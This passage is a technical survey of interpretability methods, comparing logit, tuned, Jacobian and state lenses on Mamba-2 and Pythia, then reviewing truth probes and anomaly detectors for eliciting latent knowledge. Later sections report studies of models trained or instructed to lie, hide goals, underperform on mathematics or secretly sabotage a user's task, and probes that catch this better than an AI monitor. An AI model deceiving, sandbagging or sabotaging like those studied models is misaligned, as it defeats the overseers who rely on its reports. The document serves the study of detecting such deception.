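Reading at only one position can also miss a concept that is visible at another. In Mamba-2's residual stream, "Seattle" is readable at the end of "Needle". It then drops out of the top 100 at every block while the model reads "its northern border", and returns to first place at the last position of the prompt. Wang and Reid traced "Seattle" with a third lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced together with the test.

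### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we change one number in the residual vector at block $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining blocks and shifts the final residual vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the matrix of all these sensitivities, with one row for each number in the final vector at position $t'$ and one column for each number in the intermediate vector. The Jacobian lens averages it over many positions $t$ and texts $x$, and uses the result in place of all the later blocks:

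$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe an average over the later positions $t'$, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that their code computes a sum. Wang and Reid follow the code, both in computing a sum and in leaving out the first 16 positions of each text, where transformers' activations tend to be atypical.

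The lens was fitted on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens. Each passage needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for every number in the final vector. That vector has 2,560 numbers in either model, so a fit takes about 2.6 million backward passes, which can run in batches. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens needs no training and has no target prediction to match. In Pythia, it isn't very sensitive to the choice of text. An earlier fit on 16 passages from the Pile gave recovery scores within 0.016 of the final ones.

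The Jacobian lens correctly decodes all three tokens that the logit lens got wrong in the toy model from the first section. In that model, the derivative of the later blocks is the quarter-turn matrix $M$ everywhere. $M$ sends the vector $(0, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$, which decodes to "Paris" with 87% probability, compared with the model's own 91%. The lens recovers the rotation without using any of the model's outputs. It omits the constant shift of −1 because a constant has no effect on a derivative.

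In a real network the derivative changes with the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it. For example, a unit of the "Seattle" direction in the stream might always push the output one unit towards the word "Seattle" and two units towards whichever word fits the current text, such as "Canada" in a question about borders or "Mariners" in an article about baseball. The second push is larger in any single text, but averaging over a hundred texts that each fit a different word leaves one unit towards "Seattle" and only 0.02 towards each of the other words. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady over the following tokens and similar from one text to the next.

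Training pushes the tuned lens the opposite way, toward predicting "Canada" as early as possible if the residual vector holds any clue that the answer is a country. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial transformer. On a multihop prompt about Mars, the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens scored highest and the tuned lens lowest in all six families, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on poetry and association.

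A lens that is good at finding hidden steps can be poor at predicting the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's final prediction less than even the logit lens did through most of the network. A LessWrong post, *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens also did worse at all 11 layers at recovering GPT-2's own next token. This matches the Claude result and isn't evidence against using the lens to find concepts.

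The distinction between the trained and untrained maps is less sharp in theory. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the average derivative approximates the best linear prediction of the output from the activations, and the two differ to the extent that the network is nonlinear and the activations are not Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If so, the gap between the lenses will vary from model to model.

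### Mamba-2 beside Pythia

Here are the recovery scores for the residual stream, with the best lens for each model and family in bold.

| Family | Mamba-2: logit | Mamba-2: tuned | Mamba-2: Jacobian | Pythia: logit | Pythia: tuned | Pythia: Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.441 | **0.475** | 0.296 | 0.353 | **0.470** |
| Multilingual | **0.449** | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.214 | 0.217 | **0.324** |
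| Order of operations | 0.647 | **0.666** | 0.460 | 0.583 | 0.674 | **0.736** |
| Poetry | **0.049** | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.031 | **0.063** |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | **0.058** | 0.001 | 0.002 | **0.008** |
| Typo | 0.292 | 0.279 | **0.303** | 0.287 | 0.239 | **0.377** |

The lenses reveal concepts that a recurrent model uses but does not output, about as well as they do in a transformer. With the best lens for each family, Mamba-2 scores higher on multihop, multilingual and association, and Pythia scores higher on the other three. Neither model gives readable results on poetry or association. Wang and Reid also tested a control lens with scrambled coordinates on Mamba-2's recurrent state, and it too scored 0.049 on poetry.

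Mamba-2's logit lens scores above Pythia's on all six families, even though the previous section showed that the logit lens had a much higher loss in the early layers of the first Mamba than in Pythia. These results are compatible because a lens can return the input word at twenty blocks in a row without lowering its recovery score, as long as the hidden concept ranks high at some other block.

Of the six leads, only those on multihop, multilingual and order of operations are large enough to take seriously. The lead on typo, for example, is 0.005. The standard error of a score can be as high as 0.05 with around 100 prompts in a family. Wang and Reid present such comparisons as directional and don't claim that each difference is significant.

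Even the larger leads may not come from the architecture. The test covers 63 blocks in Mamba-2 and 31 in Pythia, leaving out the last block of each, so Mamba-2 has about twice as many chances at a good rank. The extra chances can only help, though they are not independent, because neighbouring blocks have similar residual vectors. Wang and Reid also warn that the models in their study differ in training, tokeniser and competence. Mamba-2 and Pythia are more alike than most, because both were trained on the Pile, but on a separate set of 90 two-hop questions Mamba-2 answered 25 correctly and Pythia 19. If Mamba-2 works out the hidden step more often, any lens could detect that step more often.

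Comparing the lenses within one model avoids these problems, because all three read the same blocks on the same prompts. The tuned lens beats the logit lens on five families in Pythia and three in Mamba-2, but two of Pythia's five wins are by 0.003 or less, which weakens the contrast between the two models. The tuned lens is clearly better on multihop in both models, and in Pythia it is also clearly better on order of operations and worse on typo. It fell behind everywhere in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it does not do so in either of these models.

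The two models differ much more under the **Jacobian lens**. In Pythia, it scores higher than the logit lens on all six families, and the average across families rises from 0.23 to 0.33. In Mamba-2, it scores higher on three families and lower on the other three, and the average falls from 0.31 to 0.28. The largest drop in Mamba-2 is on order of operations, where the Jacobian lens scores 0.187 lower than the logit lens. In Pythia, it scores 0.153 higher on that family.

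### Why the Jacobian lens gains less on Mamba-2

Wang and Reid report several measurements that bear on the cause, though they do not name one. One is the context dependence described in the previous section. Derivatives from different texts have a mean cosine similarity of 0.033 at layer 0, against 0.537 at layer 56. If the individual matrices are about the same size, the size of their average is that size multiplied by the square root of the mean cosine, or 18% of it at layer 0, 40% at layer 32 and 73% at layer 56. Averaging therefore removes most of an early block's derivative for any one text.

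The matrices have more in common in their output directions than in their input directions. At layer 0, 16 shared output directions account for 66% of the matrices' squared size, while the best 16 shared input directions account for only 7%. A change to the early residual stream therefore tends to affect the output along the same few directions whatever the text, but the text determines which changes have this effect.

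Context dependence alone can't explain the losses, though. Every block adds its update to the stream, so each derivative at a single position is the identity matrix plus a remainder. If the remainders differed so much between texts that they averaged to zero, the Jacobian lens would be identical to the logit lens and get the same score. It scores 0.187 less, so the average remainder must be nonzero and must make the readout worse.

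Mamba-2's fitted lens does contain a candidate. From layer 0 to layer 24, a single component makes up between 86% and 51% of the squared size of $J_\ell$. It converts every input into a multiple of one fixed output vector, so where it dominates, the lens tends to rank the same words highly whatever the model is processing. The component hardly matches the derivatives measured in individual texts, and Wang and Reid could not trace its origin. Part of the mismatch may arise because they measured those derivatives at a single position, whereas the lens also includes effects on later positions.

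But the early layers of a transformer can look similar. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is also confined to a small number of directions and its readouts are mostly noise, yet it still beats the logit lens on every family. The recovery score uses the best block, so a lens can score well despite poor early readouts if its later ones are good.

The middle of the network may matter more. When Wang and Reid restricted the Jacobian lens to the middle half of each model, Pythia's multihop score fell from 0.470 to 0.404 and Mamba-2's from 0.475 to 0.313. On order of operations, Pythia's score fell from 0.736 to 0.663 and Mamba-2's from 0.460 to 0.266. Mamba-2 lost a larger share of its score than Pythia in all six families. More of its best readings must therefore come from the first or last quarter of the network, more likely the last, because its derivatives agree best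 there. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian and logit lenses converge towards the end of the network. If they also converge in Mamba-2, its Jacobian lens would work best in the layers where it adds least to the logit lens.

### One very large coordinate

Wang and Reid tested one possible cause directly. In the middle of the network, coordinate 2107, one of the 2,560 numbers in Mamba-2's residual stream, is about 128 times as large as the median coordinate. The corresponding row of $J_\ell$, which computes coordinate 2107 of the lens's output, is also unusually large. This row gives many vocabulary items a shared component, so their scores tend to move together and are harder to tell apart.

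They set this row to zero, without changing the model itself, and repeated the test:

| Family | Original lens | Row 2107 set to zero | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.335 | 0.449 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.417 | 0.647 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| Typo | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.292 |

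Removing the row lowered the Jacobian lens's scores on order of operations and multilingual, where it trails the logit lens by the widest margins. If the row were the reason for the poor scores, these two should have improved most. The Jacobian lens still beats the logit lens on the same three families. Only poetry improved noticeably, and its score stayed within the range of the scrambled control. The row evidently carries some useful information along with whatever distortion it causes.

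### Less to correct

Mamba-2's logit lens may leave less room for improvement. The Jacobian lens corrects for a difference in coordinates between the middle and end of the network, so it can improve little if the middle already uses coordinates close to those of the vocabulary. Wang and Reid's earlier *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes such a case in Huginn-0125, a transformer that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. On one prompt, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more. Like the first Mamba, Mamba-2 ties its embeddings, which could keep its residual stream closer to the vocabulary than Pythia's.

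This would explain Mamba-2's strong logit lens and the small gain from the Jacobian lens, but not the losses on multilingual and order of operations, so it is at best a partial explanation. The recurrence may not be responsible for any of these results. In Nemotron, NVIDIA's hybrid, the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on only one family, but Nemotron differs from Pythia in too many other ways to show whether recurrence is the cause.

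The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, a newer method, can be used to test the role of context. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the lens sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. Clusters with incoherent readouts get little or no weight. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it in place of the logit lens to look for hidden behaviours in the altered weights of a 4-billion-parameter transformer, and it improved the results in all 12 settings they tried.

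If derivatives from a few kinds of context are distorting Mamba-2's average, the J++ lens should recover much of the lost performance on order of operations. But it is still one fixed matrix per layer, so it wouldn't help if the same direction in the residual stream means different things in different texts. Its weights are also trained on labelled prompts with hidden steps, so a fair test would need families of prompts that weren't used to fit them.

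## Can a linear probe find the right answer when the model has been trained to give a wrong one?

Unlike the lenses, a linear probe lets researchers test directly for signs that the model takes a statement to be true, which would be most useful when the model's output is unreliable. Suppose a model can detect a security hole in a piece of code, but has been trained on careless examples to call such code safe. A person who can't check the code has only the model's answer to rely on. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The aim is to find a pattern in the activations that tracks the truth even when the output is wrong. However, researchers need the probe for questions they can't answer themselves, and they can only fit it on questions whose answers they already know.

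### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this. They fine-tuned transformers on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and each prompt names a character. If the character is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. If it is Bob, the model learns to follow a rule that is often wrong. In the addition task, for example, the prompt states a sum and then gives the name, and the model has to answer "True" or "False". Bob's rule accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one:

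| Stated sum | Correct answer (Alice) | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 = 55 | True | False |
| 21 + 34 = 65 | False | True |
| 21 + 34 = 58 | False | False |

In other tasks, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, or accepts the stated author of a book if the first name is right. These rules imitate mistakes a person might make, and they sometimes give the correct answer.

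The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. The same fine-tuned model answers for both characters, so its answers for Alice show how well it can do a task.

The experimenters then train a probe only on Alice's questions. The model's output matches the correct answer on these questions, so the probe could learn to track either one. Bob's questions distinguish the two possibilities only where his answer is wrong, as in the first two rows of the table. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers of their transformers usually still predicted the correct answer on Bob's questions. In later layers, some probes predicted the model's output instead.

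### Eleven tasks on Mamba and a transformer

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and on BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on SlimPajama, a large public text collection, so this Mamba is a different model from the one used for the tuned lenses, which was trained on the Pile. They fine-tuned each model separately on 11 of the 12 tasks.

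The probes had to generalise simultaneously from Alice to Bob and from easy questions (the easiest quarter of a task's questions) to hard ones (the hardest quarter). In arithmetic, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number, and in geography, on how small the city is. For tasks that involve reading a passage, it depends on how badly a set of Pythia models predicts the answer.

All the probes read the residual stream. They differ in how they choose their weights:

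- **Logistic regression** fits the weights that best reproduce the labels.
- **Difference in means** subtracts the average activation of the false examples from that of the true ones and uses the result as the weights.
- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** adjusts that difference so that directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway count for less.
- **Logistic regression on contrast pairs** appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn and uses both resulting activations together.
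- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** uses contrast pairs without labels, and looks for a direction in which the two answers' probabilities add up to one without both being close to a half.
- **Contrastive representation clustering (CRC)** also needs no labels, and takes the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

CCS and CRC find an axis but don't determine which end is "true", so the experimenters use some labelled examples to set the sign. Paulo and colleagues also list difference in means on contrast pairs, but they don't include it in their results tables.

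Each method yields one probe per layer, and the choice of layer matters because late layers may follow the output. Mallen and colleagues choose a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They take the earliest layer $\ell$ whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on:

$$\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, they choose the first layer that reaches 0.88.

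### How well the probes do

The table below gives averages over the 11 tasks. The probe columns show the AUROC for separating true from false on Bob's hard questions. The alarm columns are for an anomaly detector that uses the same probes.

| Method | Probe: Mamba | Probe: BTLM | Alarm: Mamba | Alarm: BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
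| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LDA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 | – | – |
| CRC, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 | – | – |

Two of these numbers are corrections to the summary table in both versions of the paper. For BTLM's logistic regression on contrast pairs, the table has 0.52, but the 11 scores in the appendix average 0.71. The 0.52 matches the score for squaring, the last task in the row, so it may be a copying error. For Mamba's LDA alarm, the table has 0.82, but the appendix scores average 0.79. The first correction matters more because it cuts Mamba's lead on that method from 0.24 to 0.05.

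Probes trained on Alice's easy questions score higher on Mamba than on BTLM with every method, but much of the lead comes from single tasks. With logistic regression, nearly half of it comes from multiplication, where Mamba scores 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. Difference in means scores 0.85 on the same task in BTLM, so the information is present in the model and logistic regression failed to find it. With difference in means, most of Mamba's lead comes from a set of science questions. There was only one fine-tuned model per task and architecture, and the tables give no error bars. The safest conclusion is that the probes work about as well on Mamba as on BTLM.

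CCS needs no labels, so it can be trained on all contexts, Bob's as well as Alice's. Doing so lowered its score to 0.54 in both models, barely better than guessing. Mallen and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their transformers. This may be because Bob's answers are as consistent as Alice's (if he accepts a statement, he rejects its negation), so CCS's consistency objective can't distinguish the truth from Bob's opinion.

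### Where there was hidden knowledge to find

The averages hide large differences between tasks, and a high score is not always evidence of hidden knowledge. The next table compares the logistic regression probes with Mamba's own answers to hard questions, all scored against the correct labels. BTLM's answers scored within 0.11 of Mamba's on every task, so the two models learned the tasks about equally well.

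| Task | Mamba's answers for Alice | Mamba's answers for Bob | Probe on Mamba, for Bob | Probe on BTLM, for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Book authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Hemisphere | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
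| Science questions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Textual inference | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The probe scores highest on sentiment, at 0.97, but Mamba's answers for Bob already score 0.86. Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 listed positive words, and that is often correct. On capitals, Mamba's answers are just as good for Bob as for Alice, and the probe scores lower than both. Mallen and colleagues also found that their transformers had trouble learning Bob's rule for capitals.

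The best evidence comes from the first four rows, where Mamba's answers are much worse for Bob than for Alice. On book authors, for example, its answers for Bob score 0.21, far below chance, because he accepts many wrong authors, while the probe scores 0.79 on the same questions. Over the four tasks, Mamba's answers average about 0.35 for Bob and 0.89 for Alice, and the probe averages 0.74. The probe recovers roughly three-quarters of the gap between Bob and Alice in Mamba, and about three-fifths in BTLM. The result is weakest on subtraction in both models.

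The probe scores near chance on both modular addition and squaring, but probably for different reasons. Modular addition means finding the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. Mamba's answers score only 0.59 on this task even for Alice, so there was little knowledge to find. On squaring, they score 0.77 for Alice, which means the model has some knowledge that the probe doesn't recover. BTLM shows the same pattern, so recurrence is unlikely to be the cause. The probe may have learned a cue that works for small numbers and fails for large ones.

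On multiplication, the probe on Mamba scores 0.83 on Bob's questions, while the model's own answers reach only 0.63 even for Alice. Mamba may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, or the probe may combine partial clues into a check that the model never makes.

### An alarm for untrustworthy answers

The anomaly detector doesn't try to recover the right answer. It only warns that the model may be answering in an unusual way. For each question, it takes the probe's score (the log-odds that the statement is true) at every layer and lists these scores in a vector $x$. It then fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to the vectors from Alice's easy questions. A new question's anomaly score is its Mahalanobis distance from them:

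$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

With a single layer, this score would be the number of standard deviations from the average. With several layers, it also accounts for which layers normally agree. If the middle and late layers both lean towards "true" or both towards "false" on Alice's questions, a question on which they disagree gets a high score, even if neither layer's value is unusual by itself. A model that computes the correct answer in its middle layers and then switches to Bob's answer could produce this pattern.

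The detector has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions without having been fitted on any of Bob's. With all six methods, it scores 0.02 to 0.06 lower on Mamba than on BTLM. With logistic regression, about three-quarters of the gap comes from textual inference, where the detector scores 0.60 on Mamba and 1.00 on BTLM. Its average score on BTLM is well below the 0.94 that Mallen and colleagues averaged with logistic regression on their transformers, so the spread among transformers is larger than the gap between BTLM and Mamba.

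A high detector score doesn't prove that the model represents the right answer internally. On modular addition, the detector reaches 0.97 on Mamba, even though the probe it relies on can't distinguish true from false on that task. The detector must be responding to something else that differs between the two contexts, perhaps the name itself. The name can't be enough on its own, because the detector reaches only 0.65 on capitals, where Mamba answers equally well for both characters. But every untrustworthy prompt in this test contains the word "Bob", and prompts outside the laboratory would have no such marker.

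### Truth probes on newer recurrent models

Since then, no one appears to have published a probe for truth, deception or hallucination on Mamba or RWKV, or on the recurrent state of any model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) probed the final state of Mamba-130M, but for sentiment, grammatical acceptability and paraphrase.

The closest work is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on the residual streams of three models from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family and several other models. *CLASP* (2026) lists Nemotron-3 among the hybrids of state-space and attention layers. The probes' training set has 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts what it has evidently been told or knows. The simplest probe averages logistic regressions from up to six layers, and the most complex is a small transformer applied to many tokens and layers together.

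The probes were tested on agents that carried out a task for a user while secretly following an instruction to do something else. Each step was followed by a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and the test compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". The probes did much worse on the smallest Nemotron-3 than on the larger ones, and most of them scored above 0.90 on the largest. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe caught more sabotage than a separate AI model that monitored the agent's actions.

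So truth-related probes can work on the residual stream of a model with recurrent layers that is much larger than the one in the Mamba experiment. However, attention layers write to the same stream, and the test doesn't separate their contribution from that of the recurrent layers. The Nemotron-3 agents also deceived because they were instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, not Nemotron-3, for the models fine-tuned to hide a goal.

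### How far to trust a probe that worked for Alice

The ambiguity in Alice's questions can lead a probe to give reversed answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained transformers to tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. In a model that always lied to the rival, a final-layer probe fitted only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 at identifying the true bit in conversations with the rival, which means its answers were almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit.

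The reversal happened in the later layers. In the models that showed it most clearly, the ally-only probes read the bit correctly at earlier layers, which supports the decision to use the earliest informative layer in Mamba. But Jayabahu also fitted two probes that were perfect on held-out conversations with the ally, and they scored 0.080 and 0.986 when the same conversations were with the rival. So a probe that does well on Alice's questions may still fail on Bob's. Paulo and colleagues could check this because they had the correct answers to Bob's questions, which someone monitoring a deployed model often wouldn't have.

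How the model learned to give wrong answers also matters. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might be lying, might believe it, or might have learned a reflex that involves no belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) draw this distinction in *Did you lie?* and found limited evidence that seven existing families of models trained to deceive believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 models that state the hidden knowledge in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Their activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on these 13, where 0.5 is guessing.

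Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on related models with their larger training set. Their most complex probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, but only 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. Both studies are harder tests of a probe than the Mamba experiment, whose quirky-model probes are trained and tested on the same model and the same kind of question.

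The fine-tuning method probably helped too. Difference in means recovered 68% of the gap between Bob's and Alice's contexts when Mallen and colleagues used LoRA, but 57% when they updated all the weights. LoRA adds a small correction to the original weights, which may leave the old knowledge easier to read. Reinforcement learning could change that knowledge in other ways. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result by Nabi in which a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as before but pointed in a different direction. A probe fitted before the training might therefore fail even though the information was still there.

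A model can also give a wrong answer when it hasn't learned the right one. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. Probes are poor at detecting false statements that the model recalls in the same way as true ones. The first four tasks in the table avoid this problem, since Mamba's answers for Alice show that it has usually learned the right answer.

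### What the residual stream leaves open

The order of the prompt also matters in a recurrent model. The arithmetic prompts put the name at the end, so Mamba has to process the sum before it reaches the name that determines which answer to give. The prompts about hemispheres and authors put the name first, so when the name is Bob, Mamba could drop anything that only Alice's answer requires from its limited state. Yet the probe scores 0.90 and 0.79 on these two tasks, so information about the truth still reaches the residual stream when the model could have discarded it.

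These prompts are short, though, and the standard probes read only the last token. In a long document, Bob's name might come thousands of tokens before the question, and the model may be more likely to drop facts that his answers never use. A fact missing from the residual stream may still be in the state, like the home town in the first section's example. Paulo and colleagues suggest trying to extract latent knowledge from the state, but their truth probes don't read it.

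## Can the recurrent state itself be decoded into words?

A lens on the residual stream can miss information that the model has stored but isn't using at the current position. The recurrent state is the natural place to look for it, but the logit lens can't read state values because they have no fixed relation to the vocabulary. Wang and Reid's state lens instead measures how each state value affects the model's later output.

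### From state values to word scores

The state lens repeats the construction of the residual Jacobian lens, with the state in place of the residual vector. Let $s_{\ell,t}$ be the state of block $\ell$ just after the update for token $t$, flattened into a single column. The lens averages the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to this column, over positions $t$ and texts $x$:

$$J^s_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad \text{StateLens}_\ell(s_{\ell,t}) = \text{LogitLens}(J^s_\ell\, s_{\ell,t})$$

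In Mamba-2 2.7B, $J^s_\ell$ has 2,560 rows, one for each number in the final residual vector, and 655,360 columns, one for each state value. Multiplying it by the state gives a vector of 2,560 numbers, which then goes through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding as usual.

This also solves the problem of arbitrary state coordinates. Replacing $s$ by $Qs$ throughout a block leaves the model's outputs unchanged and multiplies the derivative by $Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, since $(J^s Q^{-1})(Qs) = J^s s$, so the lens gives the same words in either coordinate system.

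A state value can influence the output by two routes. The block may read it out at the current token, through $C_t$, or carry it forward to the next state, through $A_{t+1}$, and read it out later. Write $H$ for the sum of the final residual vectors, $r_t$ for the effect of the state through the current readout alone, and $g_t$ for its effect through both routes. Then, working backwards from the end of the text,

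$$r_t = \frac{\partial H}{\partial y_t}\, C_t, \qquad g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

The full-path lens averages $g_t$, and the readout-only lens averages $r_t$. Both include the effects that the current readout $y_t$ has on later tokens through higher blocks. The recurrence is exact because a block computes its later $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the residual stream that enters it, which its own state can't affect.

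Suppose a state value holds "Seattle" for three tokens, shrinking by 10% at each step, and the model reads it only at the third token. Then $r$ is 0, 0 and 1 at the three positions, with an average of 0.33, and $g$ is 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with an average of 0.90. Each lens applies its average at every position, so even the readout-only lens would show "Seattle" at the first token, where the model isn't reading it.

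The two versions differ more in how they weigh state values against one another. For a value with decay factor $a_t$, the sum of the full-path effects can be rewritten as

$$\sum_t g_t = \sum_t w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = a_t w_{t-1} + 1$$

with $w$ starting from zero. If the model reads every value equally at every position, the full-path lens multiplies the weight of a value with a constant decay of 0.5 by about 2. With a decay of 0.99, the multiplier averages about 40 over the length of the fitting texts. The full-path lens therefore favours long-lived content. Wang and Reid also use this formula to compute the lens without storing a separate derivative for every token.

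The choice between the two versions has mattered little in tests so far. Both beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six families of hidden steps in the middle half of Mamba-2. Similarly, in transformers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the residual lens gives qualitatively similar results when it includes only effects on the current token. A possible reason, given in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, is that the residual lens's derivatives are largest between a position and itself, and at a few other special positions. The recovery scores below are for the full-path version.

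Fitting works the same way as for the residual lens. It uses 1,000 WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens and no labels or target predictions.

### Recovery on Mamba-2

Wang and Reid tested the state lens on the same six families of prompts, at the same positions and over the same 63 blocks as the residual lenses, so it had no more chances at a good rank than the residual lenses did. The second column of the table gives the highest score among the three residual lenses.

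| Family | Best residual lens | State lens | Scrambled state | Residual + state | Residual + scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 (Jacobian) | 0.557 | 0.021 | **0.679** | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 (logit) | 0.615 | 0.056 | **0.647** | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.666 (tuned) | 0.795 | 0.164 | **0.807** | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.049 (logit) | 0.101 | 0.049 | **0.114** | 0.092 |
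| Association | 0.058 (Jacobian) | **0.237** | 0.022 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Typo | 0.303 (Jacobian) | 0.706 | 0.040 | **0.714** | 0.350 |

The state lens scores higher than every residual lens on all six families. On order of operations, it scores 0.795, against 0.666 for the tuned lens and 0.460 for the residual Jacobian lens. The largest gain is on the typo family, from 0.303 to 0.706. If all the corrected words had the same rank, this gain would move them from about 25th place to about fourth.

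A plausible reason the state lens does better is that the test reads only one position. The state at that position still contains what the block wrote at earlier positions, whereas the residual stream contains only what the model has computed or retrieved for the current token. Mamba-2's residual Jacobian lens is weak, but that can't fully explain the result, because the state lens also beats the logit and tuned lenses.

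For the scrambled-state control, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's values among its coordinates before applying the lens, so each value was multiplied by the wrong column of $J^s_\ell$. If the scores came from the lens matrix alone, or from the number of values, they would remain high after shuffling, but they mostly collapse. The control's highest score, 0.164, is on order of operations, probably because the hidden steps there are small numbers, which are few and common, so a lens can list the right one by luck.

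The evidence is weakest for poetry. The state lens scores 0.101, about twice the control's 0.049, but a lens would score 0.1 if every planned word ranked 63rd. With 98 prompts, the standard error of a score that low can be as high as 0.03. Adding the residual readout raises the score to 0.114, but a control that scrambles the added state reaches 0.092, so most of the apparent gain over the residual lens doesn't depend on what the state contains. These results are too weak to show that Mamba-2 plans its rhymes, in the state or anywhere else.

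### Adding the two readouts

Both lenses produce vectors in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so they can be added. Wang and Reid first scaled each vector to length 1:

$$\text{Joint}_\ell = \text{LogitLens}\left(\frac{J_\ell h_\ell}{\|J_\ell h_\ell\|} + \frac{J^s_\ell s_\ell}{\|J^s_\ell s_\ell\|}\right)$$

Scaling keeps the longer vector from dominating the ranking. The unscaled sum beat the residual lens on all six families but beat the state lens on only two, whereas the scaled sum beat both lenses on five.

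Adding the readouts can help even when neither ranks the hidden concept highly. Suppose "Seattle" scores 3 in each readout. Ten wrong words score 4 in the residual readout and 0 in the state readout, and ten others do the reverse. "Seattle" is 11th in both lists, but it ranks first in the sum with a score of 6. Every other word scores at most 4, because no wrong word scores highly in both readouts.

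If the residual readout gave "Seattle" a score of 0, the readout's ten wrong words would still score 4 in the sum and push "Seattle" down the list. This is probably why the joint readout doesn't help on association, where the residual Jacobian lens scores only 0.058 and mostly adds noise.

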